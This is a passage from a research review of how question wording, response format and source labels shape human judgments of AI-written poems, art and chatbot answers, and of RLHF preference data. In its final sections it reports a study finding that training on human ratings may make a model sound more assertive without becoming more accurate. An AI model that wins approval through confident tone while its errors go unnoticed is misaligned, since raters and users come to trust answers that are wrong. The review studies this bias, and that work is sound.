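Here α_i measures how readily person i says "human", γ_j measures how human picture j looks to people in general, and β is the extra chance that a person says "human" when the picture is their favourite. The estimate of β was 22.1 percentage points. For example, if 55% of people call a picture human and a respondent says "human" 5 points more often than average, the equation predicts a 60% chance that this respondent calls the picture human when it is not their favourite, and about 82% when it is.

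The link was positive for all 50 pictures, and almost the same size for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). It was just as strong among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, so it can't be mainly because people love famous paintings and know who painted them. The link was also just as strong among people who said they had mainly looked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands.

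Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, including that people may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, as they do when a label says so. Respondents in this test could even have picked their favourite from the pictures they had already called human. The link between preferring a picture and believing a person made it was stronger among respondents who disliked AI art (24.8 points in the most negative group, 16.6 in the most positive), which fits this explanation. Nearly half of the most negative group still chose an AI-made favourite, and four in five of those people believed a person had made it.

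Alternatively, people may treat their enjoyment as evidence, reasoning that a picture that moves them must come from a human mind. Some respondents gave roughly this explanation. When explanations mentioned things like beauty, soul or meaning, respondents answered "human" 80% of the time, compared with 22% when they used words like "generic" or "soulless". But only 1.7% of the explanations contained the favourable words, so few people gave this reason.

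In the other two explanations, liking a picture and believing a person made it don't affect each other. A respondent might sense intention in a picture, and that impression might raise both answers. Or respondents might want to be consistent, and so hesitate to name as their favourite a picture they have just attributed to a machine.

The data cannot separate these accounts because nobody manipulated either the enjoyment or the belief. Fixed effects remove what is constant about a person or a picture, but if one respondent sees intention in a painting where others see none, that reaction is still part of β. The difference between opinion groups doesn't separate the accounts either, since even people who admire AI art may value human authorship.

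Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would help separate the two explanations. It would give people an unrelated source of pleasure and remind some of them that this was affecting their mood. If people use pleasure as evidence of a human artist, those reminded should discount it, and the link between pleasure and belief in a human artist should weaken. If belief causes the enjoyment, the reminder should change little. The experiment would not show whether asking who made the art affects ratings. Testing that would require a group that never gets the question, and everyone in the art test got it.

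### Poems rated before each guess

The best-known experiment with text is in Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. In it, 696 people read ten poems, five by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky and five by ChatGPT 3.5 in the style of other poets. They rated each poem on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. One group was told that named poets had written all the poems, and another that an AI program had. The remaining 230 people were told nothing about who wrote the poems, and after rating each one they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

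This group, which wasn't told who wrote the poems, gave the AI poems an average quality rating of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. It also judged the AI poems to be human-written 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the human poems. Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to follow, then mistook that liking for a sign of a human poet because they expected AI poetry to be worse. In support of this, the AI poems' advantage in passing as human disappeared once the analysis took the quality ratings into account. But that could also happen if readers guessed who wrote a poem first and rated it accordingly.

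Chen and colleagues reanalysed the group that wasn't told who wrote the poems, using fixed effects for readers and poems. Each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of guessing that a human wrote it. The increase was nearly the same for AI and human poems. Judging authorship by quality worked badly in this set because the higher-rated poems were more likely to be AI-written.

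Readers who saw a poet's name gave scores 0.81 points higher than readers who saw the AI label. Among readers who were not told the author, poems that a reader believed a human wrote scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same reader attributed to AI. If a guess affects enjoyment as strongly as a label does, belief could explain almost all of the 0.89-point gap, even if readers' enjoyment did not influence their guesses. But a guess probably has a weaker effect, because it is usually less certain than a label and these labels also named well-known poets. Enjoyment could then have influenced the guesses too.

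Collecting ratings before asking who wrote the text doesn't stop readers' beliefs from influencing the ratings, because readers can form a belief about the source before anyone asks. They learned from the consent page that the study was about perceptions of authorship, and from the second poem onwards they knew that the source question was coming. The design also can't show whether the question changed the ratings, because the untold group differed from the labelled groups both in having no label and in having to guess. A fourth group with no label and no guess would have isolated the effect of asking.

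### Saving the source question for the end

Asking people who wrote one item can affect how they rate the next, so some researchers collect all the quality ratings before mentioning authorship. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or was not wrong. A university student wrote one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants first compared the passages on ten qualities, such as which was more intelligent or came from a more trustworthy author. After collecting these ratings, the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. They chose this order so that preconceptions about computers and guesses about the study's purpose would not affect the quality judgments.

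Between the two blocks, they checked whether anyone already suspected that a machine had written the passages. They asked which group had written them and offered three kinds of student, plus "some other source" for people to fill in. They left AI off the list because naming it would have suggested the idea. Only seven people wrote it in. More people probably had some suspicion, since someone with a vague doubt could easily have ticked one of the student groups.

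Withholding the source also raises an ethical concern. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) used the same order with 42 students, who rated 20 short texts for quality before learning that an AI had written some of them. The researchers considered the omission mildly deceptive. They explained it afterwards and let the students withdraw their data, though none did.

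In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to text that people had written and a model had then revised. Each of their 214 participants read four posts, one original and three revised by AI, and rated how trustworthy and transparent they were. The introduction to the study did not mention AI. Later, participants saw the posts again and said whether they thought a person had written each one without AI.

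The researchers kept the parts separate because thinking about authorship might make people harsher on posts they suspected were written by AI. They cite earlier work by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted a profile less when they suspected AI had written it, but only if they believed the set contained both human and AI profiles, not if they believed AI had written them all. This is some evidence that wondering about the source affects readers' judgments. But these readers had a false belief about the whole set, so the result doesn't show what asking about authorship would do by itself.

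On LinkedIn, revision made almost no difference to trust. The revised posts scored 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125. Joos and colleagues think this is because readers rarely noticed the revision and so had no reason to penalise it.

This average is a weak test of whether suspicion lowers ratings, because people often suspected the wrong posts. They later identified 43% of the revised posts as involving AI, but also 22% of the originals. If each suspicion lowered a post's rating by 0.4 points, a large penalty, it would reduce the revised posts' average by only about 0.08 points more than the originals', a difference the confidence interval cannot exclude. The average ratings of AI and human text could therefore be nearly equal even if raters substantially penalize each post that sounds like AI.

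At the end of the survey, 64% of participants agreed that whether a post sounded like AI had influenced their ratings. They may have wondered about this from the start, even though the introduction didn't mention AI. But they had just answered a series of questions about the posts' source, which could also have prompted them to agree. Participants who agreed had rated the revised posts somewhat lower than the originals, but the survey can't show whether suspecting AI caused the lower ratings.

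### Human-likeness as a measure of quality

Researchers have also used the source question to measure quality, counting it in a model's favour if readers often mistook its text for human writing. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this worked with GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models. Each of 780 crowd workers read five stories, news articles or recipes and rated them on a four-point scale from "Definitely human-written" to "Definitely machine-generated". The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2. With GPT-3 they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, yet they chose one of the two "definitely" options in about half of their answers.

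The researchers also asked workers for their reasons and sorted 150 of the responses about GPT-3. Of the labels assigned, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Workers often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, citing spelling mistakes, formality and clarity both as signs of a human writer and as signs of a machine. Agreement between workers was close to zero. Brief training helped little. The most effective version, three practice texts with the answers explained, raised accuracy to 55%, but the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

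The source question may have drawn the crowd workers' attention to form, but these two studies can't establish this because they collected reasons differently. The crowd workers explained themselves in their own words, and unless they were certain that a text was human, the next question asked what they would change to make it seem more human-like, which invites comments on style. The LinkedIn participants instead agreed or disagreed with listed factors, and 96% said that content had guided their ratings of trust and transparency. A proper comparison would randomly assign readers of the same texts to a source question or a quality question, then ask both groups for reasons in the same way.

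Even if readers were good at recognising human-likeness, it would be a poor substitute for quality. The table compares how often people guessed the source correctly with how they rated the work.

| Material | Correct guesses | Ratings of AI or computer work compared with human work |
|---|---|---|
| Art (Chamberlain and colleagues) | 52% | About the same |
| Poems, untold group (Porter and Machery) | 47% | Higher |
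| Moral explanations (Aharoni and colleagues) | 71% | Higher |
| LinkedIn posts, without "don't know" answers (Joos and colleagues) | 57% | About the same |

People preferred the AI's work for both poems and moral explanations, but only the poems would pass a test of human-likeness. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's explanations may have revealed that an AI wrote them, although participants more often cited word choice and length. Whatever the clue was, a developer who wanted those explanations to pass as human-written might have to make them less like the ones people preferred.

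The LinkedIn posts show a similar conflict. When a model added a new idea to a post as well as refining it, readers gave the post higher trust ratings than when the model only refined it, but they also identified it as AI more often (48.6% of the time against 38.7%). The original authors had not supplied or checked the added ideas, so the higher trust did not mean the posts were more accurate.

High ratings from ordinary readers do not prove that a text is good. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a reply to Porter and Machery, Davis (2024) judges the AI poems much more harshly than their participants did. Researchers can often test practical texts more directly. Clark and colleagues advise researchers to consider whether a text is useful for its purpose instead of whether it seems human. For a recipe, that could mean asking people to cook from it.

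## Experiments that change the wording or form of the question

Wording can influence a judgment even when a question never mentions authorship. Survey researchers usually test this with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of a question about the same items. Such experiments on people judging AI text seem to be rare. In the closest one, people judged the routes of a simulated delivery van. Most of the evidence on text comes from researchers who changed the response format instead of the wording.

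### Questions that papers did not report

AI research papers have often left out the wording of their evaluation questions, so readers could not check it. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, randomly sampled 81 papers on text generation from conferences in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 51 included human evaluation, but only 8 of the 51 gave the question. Schoch and colleagues argued that wording could determine which model scored higher, and gave three examples, all hypothetical because so few papers had printed their questions.

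One example is a leading comparison, such as "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", where A comes from the researcher's own model. A neutral version would ask how the two sentences compare in fluency. The leading version suggests that A is better and leaves no obvious way to answer that B is. If the suggestion adds a constant bonus of 0.3 for A inside the logistic function, raters will choose A 57% of the time when the two sentences are equally fluent. The researcher could largely cancel the bonus by asking half the raters how much more fluent B is than A.

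Another example is demand characteristics, which are cues that let raters guess what the researcher wants. Suppose a model rewrites sentences in a formal style and always ends them with a full stop. The researcher, without noticing the connection, tells raters that sentences ending in a full stop are more formal than those ending in an exclamation mark. Raters may guess that the researcher wants this model to win, and crowd workers who need the researcher's approval to get paid have a reason to favour it. But the instruction also defines formality, so a rater who simply follows it would favour the same model without thinking about what the researcher wants.

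The remaining example is about anchoring. A researcher who has read a model's outputs for months illustrates the task with "formal" sentences that happen to resemble those outputs. Raters then treat these sentences as the standard, which favours the researcher's model even though the question is neutral.

To support these examples, Schoch and colleagues cited experiments from other fields. In one, by Dell and colleagues, people tended to prefer a technology when they knew the interviewer had developed it, even if it was the worse one. Telling people who developed a technology is closer to adding a source label than to changing a question's wording. The survey of papers therefore shows that readers could seldom check for a wording effect, but it does not show that wording changed any published result.

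Schoch and colleagues wanted researchers to publish the wording, order and definitions of their questions along with details about the raters. In a more recent review, *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) make a similar complaint about training data. They treat reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as survey research and find that it falls short of survey standards, including on whether the questions measure the intended quality.

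### Asking about outcomes or decisions

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording directly. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then saw pairs of short routes from the same starting square and chose one route from each pair.

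There are at least two sensible ways to compare such routes. Partial return is the number of points the van earns along the route. Regret is the number of points the route throws away, compared with the best possible driving:

regret = best possible score from the start − (points earned on the route + best possible score from where the route ends)

In the researchers' driving example, one route earns more points even though the other shows better driving. Suppose the destination is five moves away, so the best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. Route A takes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last one. It earns −2 points and ends eight moves from the destination, where the best remaining score is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5. Route B takes three moves towards the destination. It earns −3 points, but the best remaining score is 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3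 + 48) = 0. Route A is therefore better when judged by partial return, but Route B is better when judged by regret.

An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume which of these they used:

- partial return: P(A preferred to B) = logistic(return of A − return of B)
- regret: P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

For the two routes above, raters would choose A 73% of the time if they judged by partial return and less than 1% of the time if they judged by regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong criterion will misinterpret each choice. For example, if raters pick B because it is well driven, an algorithm that assumes partial return may infer that they dislike coins.

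The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three questions. One group got the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Another was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage them to judge by partial return, and the third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. Each group had nine people, who each judged 50 pairs of paths, and everyone received the same training.

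People's choices agreed with partial return 65.2% of the time under the question about immediate outcomes and 54.8% under the neutral question, a statistically significant difference. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. Choices agreed with regret 68.7% of the time under that question and 69.9% under the neutral one.

A likely explanation is that people asked which path they prefer already think about how well the van is driven, so asking about decision-making doesn't change what they judge. But the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points even if every choice were an independent observation.

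The positive result is also less certain than its p-value indicates, because the statistical tests treated the roughly 870 choices as independent observations when they came from only 18 people. Some people may lean towards partial return whatever the question. If this tendency varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 10.4-point difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is not quite significant. The choices of the group asked about decision-making also fitted partial return slightly better than the neutral group's did, although its question was not intended to have that effect. This could be a chance difference between small groups, or any specific question may make people choose more consistently.

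The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment. Some had failed a test of the rules, and others had preferred a route that ended with the van hitting a sheep, the worst possible outcome. Because the second reason depends on people's choices, the wording could have influenced who stayed in the sample. However, the shares removed from the three groups were fairly similar, from 50% to 59%.

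The two criteria fit the earlier model in which a question sets the weights. Raters who follow partial return give weight only to the points earned, while those who follow regret weight those points and the change in the van's prospects equally. Plots of the choices show that prospects still mattered under all three questions, so the question about immediate outcomes seems to have reduced the weight on prospects without removing it. The researchers considered, but did not use, a question about which path would be better if the task ended there. That wording excludes the van's future more clearly and might have had a larger effect.

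A follow-up experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. This separates regret, which measures only the quality of the decision, from a criterion that also counts luck. Under regret, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if it wins. With ten people per group, neither the question about decision-making nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved choices significantly towards its intended criterion. The researchers wrote the new question to make people count luck, but it significantly improved the fit with regret instead.

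### Training raters and showing them scores

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried stronger interventions. In one experiment they showed each route's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the numbers. In another they taught people to calculate one of the two, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and then asked for their choices. In a further experiment they taught people the same way but asked for choices in a new task about a spaceship. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the intended criterion, first in the control group and then in the group that received the intervention.

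| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, with a matching question | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| The same training, choices in a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

For partial return, changing the question had about half the effect of training. This comparison understates the effect of wording, because the trained groups also got a different question. People trained on partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far", while their control group was asked which path they preferred. The control group had also learned what "score so far" meant, so the researchers could have asked untrained people the more explicit question. That would have shown how much of the 21.8-point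 gain came from the training.

Displaying the numbers worked for both criteria, but it requires already knowing how to score a route. If developers could calculate the quality of a chatbot's answers this way, they would need raters much less. Training is more practical, but its effects did not always carry over to a new task. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate there than those who had learned partial return, and their choices agreed with regret no more often than the control group's. The researchers suspect fatigue, though the control group's choices already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

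Closer agreement with a criterion did not always lead to better training data either. When the algorithm learned from people trained to use partial return, it drove comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a known weakness of learning from partial return. Data from both reworded questions produced near-optimal driving more often than the control data did, even though the question about decision-making had not measurably changed people's choices. The researchers based this comparison on graphs, without a statistical test.

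### What carries over to judging text

In the van experiment, the researchers had taught everyone the scoring rules and could calculate which route each criterion favoured. Nobody can do this for most chatbot answers, so the 10-point shift is not an estimate of how much changing the question would shift votes on text. Raters of text might be easier to influence because they have no points to count, or harder to influence because they have firmer opinions about writing than about delivery routes.

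People asked "Which do you prefer?" have to supply their own criterion. Here they mostly used one close to regret, while much of the research on learning from preferences assumes partial return. The choice of criterion could also matter when a chatbot asks which country a user lives in before answering a tax question. Its reply has a poor immediate outcome, since the user still knows nothing about the tax, but it may be the better decision. Raters could reasonably prefer a direct answer when asked about the immediate outcome and the request for more information when asked about the decision, so a developer who combined their votes would be mixing two different measurements.

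Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between their criteria mostly disappears in training on single replies, because each example contains only one step. Their results therefore apply more directly to long conversations and to AI agents that work through many steps.

The nearest recent test on text reworded the material being rated rather than the question. In a small survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated chatbot requests from 1 to 100 on whether an accurate and helpful response would be harmful in the real world. They saw two pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording within each pair. The average difference within a pair was 0.64 standard deviations, ignoring direction. Some of this is noise, because chance differences can't cancel out when direction is ignored. With 15 people, chance alone would produce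 an average of roughly 0.2 if the calculation used each person's paired ratings.

This suggests that judgments of harm depend on how a request is phrased, but it does not test question framing, because the question to the raters stayed the same. With only two pairs, one unusual phrase could account for much of the effect.

### Ratings and choices for the same answers

Researchers have compared response formats on text more thoroughly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Separately, they collected choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. In 500 comparisons by people, the formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

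Most mismatches involved ties. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two formats produced different winners. Ratings produced ties more often than direct choices did (40.8% against 30.9%). This is probably because about 80% of the scores were above 4 and many were the maximum of 7. If two answers both score 7, they tie, even if a rater would prefer one when comparing them side by side.

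Even the reversals may not come from the format, because raters also disagree when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority view of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the labels may combine different numbers of raters, but it suggests that much of the mismatch between formats is ordinary disagreement among raters.

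Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed one source of this noise by having the same people use both formats. Their 33 annotators, students in a graduate computer science course, judged pairs of answers to 720 prompts from an Anthropic dataset. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The instructions asked about "quality" without defining it.

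People's choices matched their own ratings exactly 60% of the time and contradicted them outright 12% of the time. Two people using the same format matched exactly 54% of the time for ratings and 59% for choices. Judgments therefore matched about as often when one person used both formats as when two people used the same one.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Their data fit that explanation, but nobody in the experiment used the same format twice. People change some of their answers when they repeat the same task a few weeks later, and without knowing how many, it is impossible to say how much of the 40% mismatch came from the format. The same problem affects their finding that the formats produced mostly different sets of disputed answers. Only two people judged each pair, so one careless judgment could make an item disputed.

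Their results are clearer on reliability, where direct choices and ratings scored about the same. A standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance gave 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for preferences worked out from ratings. They did not find the usual advantage of direct choices, which developers often assume and *Tracing How Annotators Think* also reports.

The overall pattern was also the same in both formats. People chose the answer in first position more often than the one in second position when they compared the two directly (43% to 37%), and they rated the first-position answers higher when they saw each answer separately. Many individual labels can change without affecting the overall result, as long as the changes go in both directions about equally often. A change of format can alter a ranking only if it consistently favours one kind of answer.

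Bansal and colleagues found that which of two reward models did better depended on whether people rated answers or chose between them. They trained one reward model on ratings and the other on choices, both collected from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for unselected answers. When people rated each answer instead, the choice-trained model's picks improved on unselected answers by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's picks by 5 points.

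A developer who used only direct choices would have concluded that training on choices was better, while one who used only ratings would have seen no real difference. Bansal and colleagues say that each format favours the model trained on it. For ratings, however, the gap was 0.7 points, far too small to distinguish from zero with 553 instructions, so it is safer to say that the clear winner under direct choices was no longer a winner under ratings.

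### Costs and rankings in four formats

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) compared four response formats at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. Twenty people judged eight answers to one question about audio testing, two from each of four language models. Five people used each format. The first group rated each answer from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, and the second said whether they agreed that it met each criterion. The third chose between answers in every possible pair. The fourth used best-worst scaling, picking the best and worst of four answers at a time.

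| Format | Ranking of the models | Minutes per person | Estimated cost of a full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 26 | €169 |
| Agreement | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 33 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst scaling | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama, Luminous | 38 | €2,179 |
| Choice between two | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral | 61 | €3,673 |

GPT-4 came first in every format, while the order of the other models varied. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral was always last, but it came second in their best-worst scaling scores. These differences are weak evidence that the format matters. On the 1-to-5 scale, for example, the three lower-ranked models averaged 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72, and another five raters could easily have put them in a different order. The researchers say that groups of five raters are too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

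How the researchers selected and combined the answers probably mattered more than the format. They picked one good and one bad answer from each model and pooled the scores. Luminous produced the highest-scoring single answer in three of the four formats, but its bad answer was just a column of letters. GPT-4 ranked first because neither of its answers was very bad.

The cost estimates are also uncertain. Most of the difference in cost comes from the number of people a full study would need, which Popp and colleagues estimated from the effects they saw with five people per format. They put it at 32 for ratings and between 285 and 382 for the other formats. Comparing every pair did take people more than twice as long as giving ratings, and three of the five who did it found it tedious or exhausting.

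The interviews revealed a problem with wording that changing the question's format would not solve. Nine of the 20 participants had trouble deciding whether an answer was honest. Some thought of honesty as a matter of emotion, and some said they would need to know what the author had intended, which is hard to establish for a language model. The researchers had defined honesty as a combination of correctness, relevance, completeness and keeping to the source text, so participants who relied on the everyday meaning of the word were judging something different.

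The agreement format is also open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Suppose 10% of raters always agree and the others judge honestly. If 80% of the honest raters find one answer clear and 60% find another clear, the recorded figures will be 82% and 64%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. Researchers can detect this by asking another random group whether the same answer is unclear. For the first answer, 28% would say yes, so the two figures would add up to 110%, when they should add up to about 100% without automatic agreement.

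Negative wording can cause its own errors, since a hurried rater may read "not clear" as "clear". This misreading also raises the total above 100% for a good answer but lowers it below 100% for a bad one, so testing both kinds of answer would help tell the two problems apart. Researchers have tried negated questions on automated judges, but neither the van experiment nor the Fraunhofer comparison included a reversed question for human raters.

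Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned the rating page in a follow-up reported in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*. They replaced the separate scales for each criterion with one agreement scale, put a verbal label on every point, and kept the text visible while people scrolled. They also added an introduction and made the definitions easier to find. Five new raters gave the middle score 33 times out of 400, compared with 59 times for the five who had used the old page.

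Raters may have been more willing to take a side because the labels were clearer, or they may have understood the criteria better. The new raters also spent about 16 minutes longer on the task, partly because they wrote much longer comments. Having to explain a rating may discourage noncommittal scores. Because so many features changed together and each group had only five people, the result cannot show which change mattered or whether the two groups just had different habits.

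## Overall quality, specific faults, and the pull of tone, length and formatting

If tone, length and formatting sway raters who give an overall judgment, one remedy is to ask them something narrower, such as whether an answer contains a factual error. Machine translation researchers have long experience with this remedy. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who give a single score tend to put fluency ahead of accuracy, and that several reviews therefore recommend separate criteria. But scores on separate criteria still tend to rise and fall together, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that separating the criteria is "necessary but not sufficient".

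A narrower question can change which text raters score highest. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people scored four versions of advice for someone seeking help online. Two versions started from replies by OpenAI's GPT-4o and two from human comments on Reddit, and a model then revised them with or without expert guidance. GPT-4o's advice, revised without expert guidance, came first when raters considered long-term benefit, but not when they rated how much they preferred each version. This doesn't show that people judged long-term benefit well. To find out whether a narrow question keeps tone, length and formatting from affecting a rating, researchers need an independent check of each answer's faults.

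### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the most direct test. The test used older models, such as Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command, so the models' error rates don't describe current chatbots, but the way people rate text has probably changed less.

They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by four models and by human writers. One group of crowd workers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no to questions about ten kinds of error:

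- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting as if the chatbot were a person
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then tested how well the second group's error marks predicted the first group's scores:

predicted score = constant − sum of (weight of each error × 1 if raters marked it, otherwise 0)

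They fitted the weights with Lasso regression, which penalises large weights, so errors that add little to predicting the scores get a weight of exactly zero. Six of the ten errors got a weight above zero. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less.

The errors that got no weight were also the rarest, and the method tends to give rare errors no weight. In its usual form, with the penalty Hosking and colleagues chose, an error marked in 1% of texts gets no weight unless it lowers the score by about a full point. The penalty would reduce the weight for refusals by roughly half a point and the weight for factual errors, which were more common, by 0.2, so it can't explain why factual errors counted for less than refusals.

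Unreliable error marks might partly explain the small weight of factual errors. The error group agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance) and most about refusals (0.94). Suppose a real factual error lowers the overall score by one point, and 20% of texts contain one. If raters mark only 4% of texts, and half of those marks are wrong, the marked texts will score only about 0.3 points lower than the rest. Three things could explain the small weight: the overall raters cared little about accuracy, they didn't notice the errors, or the error group marked the wrong texts. Only the error group was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

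### Mismatched answers and the halo effect

Hosking and colleagues also included mismatched answers to check that raters were paying attention. Raters saw two texts by the same model, one of them written for a different request. The mismatched text should do badly on relevance, but on average it should contain no more false statements than the model's other texts.

Raters scored the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time, and they correctly marked it as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request. They did not mark it more often for repetition or refusals. But they did mark it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The instructions gave the example of a correct but irrelevant answer, which should still pass on facts.

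The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of a text and then expect a bad one to contain more errors. This is a reverse halo effect, in which one bad quality lowers judgments of others. Factual errors also have a simpler explanation. If the request concerns a lamp and the answer describes a kettle, a rater might reasonably mark "it boils a litre of water" as false. That explanation doesn't apply to self-contradiction, which depends only on the text itself, so the extra contradictions raters marked are better evidence of a halo effect.

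### Factual errors in assertive answers

To test whether style has a similar effect to irrelevance, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden style instructions. One was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, and another was to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Separate groups of crowd workers again rated overall quality and marked errors in the resulting 1,500 answers, while a further group rated the answers' assertiveness and complexity.

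Changing the tone could also change an answer's factual content. For example, Command explained how to make ordinary gin when asked for a sloe gin recipe in the cautious tone. The researchers therefore marked the errors in a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals and shows the gaps in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by researchers | Gap | Gap for misrepresenting the request |
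|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 | 16.7 |

The crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Tone affected the workers' judgments even though they had been asked specifically about factual errors and advised to look things up. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they marked.

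The exact gaps are uncertain. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per style, so each of their percentages represents 6 to 15 answers with factual errors. The gap was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a standard error of roughly 8. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, which could have influenced close calls. But the crowd workers' rates differed between styles by more than chance would usually produce, and in the opposite direction from the researchers' rates.

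Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality. The correlation was 0.68, so either rating would statistically account for about 46% of the variation in the other. Complexity also correlated with quality, at 0.53. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so one rater's mood cannot explain the link. But good answers may sound more assertive because they are good. The assertiveness item also asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and persuasiveness overlaps with quality.

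A developer who trains a model on such ratings may therefore make it sound more confident without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command at the same level of rated quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak.

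The experiment also can't show whether the narrow question reduced the influence of tone. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5 but answered yes or no about factual errors, so the two effects have no common scale. Asking about errors may have reduced the bias somewhat and still left it large.

### Looking for errors before giving a score

The people who marked errors then gave each answer an overall score. In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those from people who rated only overall quality. For almost every kind of error, the error marks correlated more strongly with the overall scores from the people who had marked errors first. The researchers call this priming, meaning that the earlier questions influenced how people answered the later one.

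That is plausible, but the design would produce stronger correlations even without priming. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that an answer contains a false date, and someone in the other group does not. The first rater will mark a factual error and may also lower the overall score, so these two judgments will match better because both reflect the same mistake. Correlating both groups' overall scores with error marks from other people would have avoided this problem.

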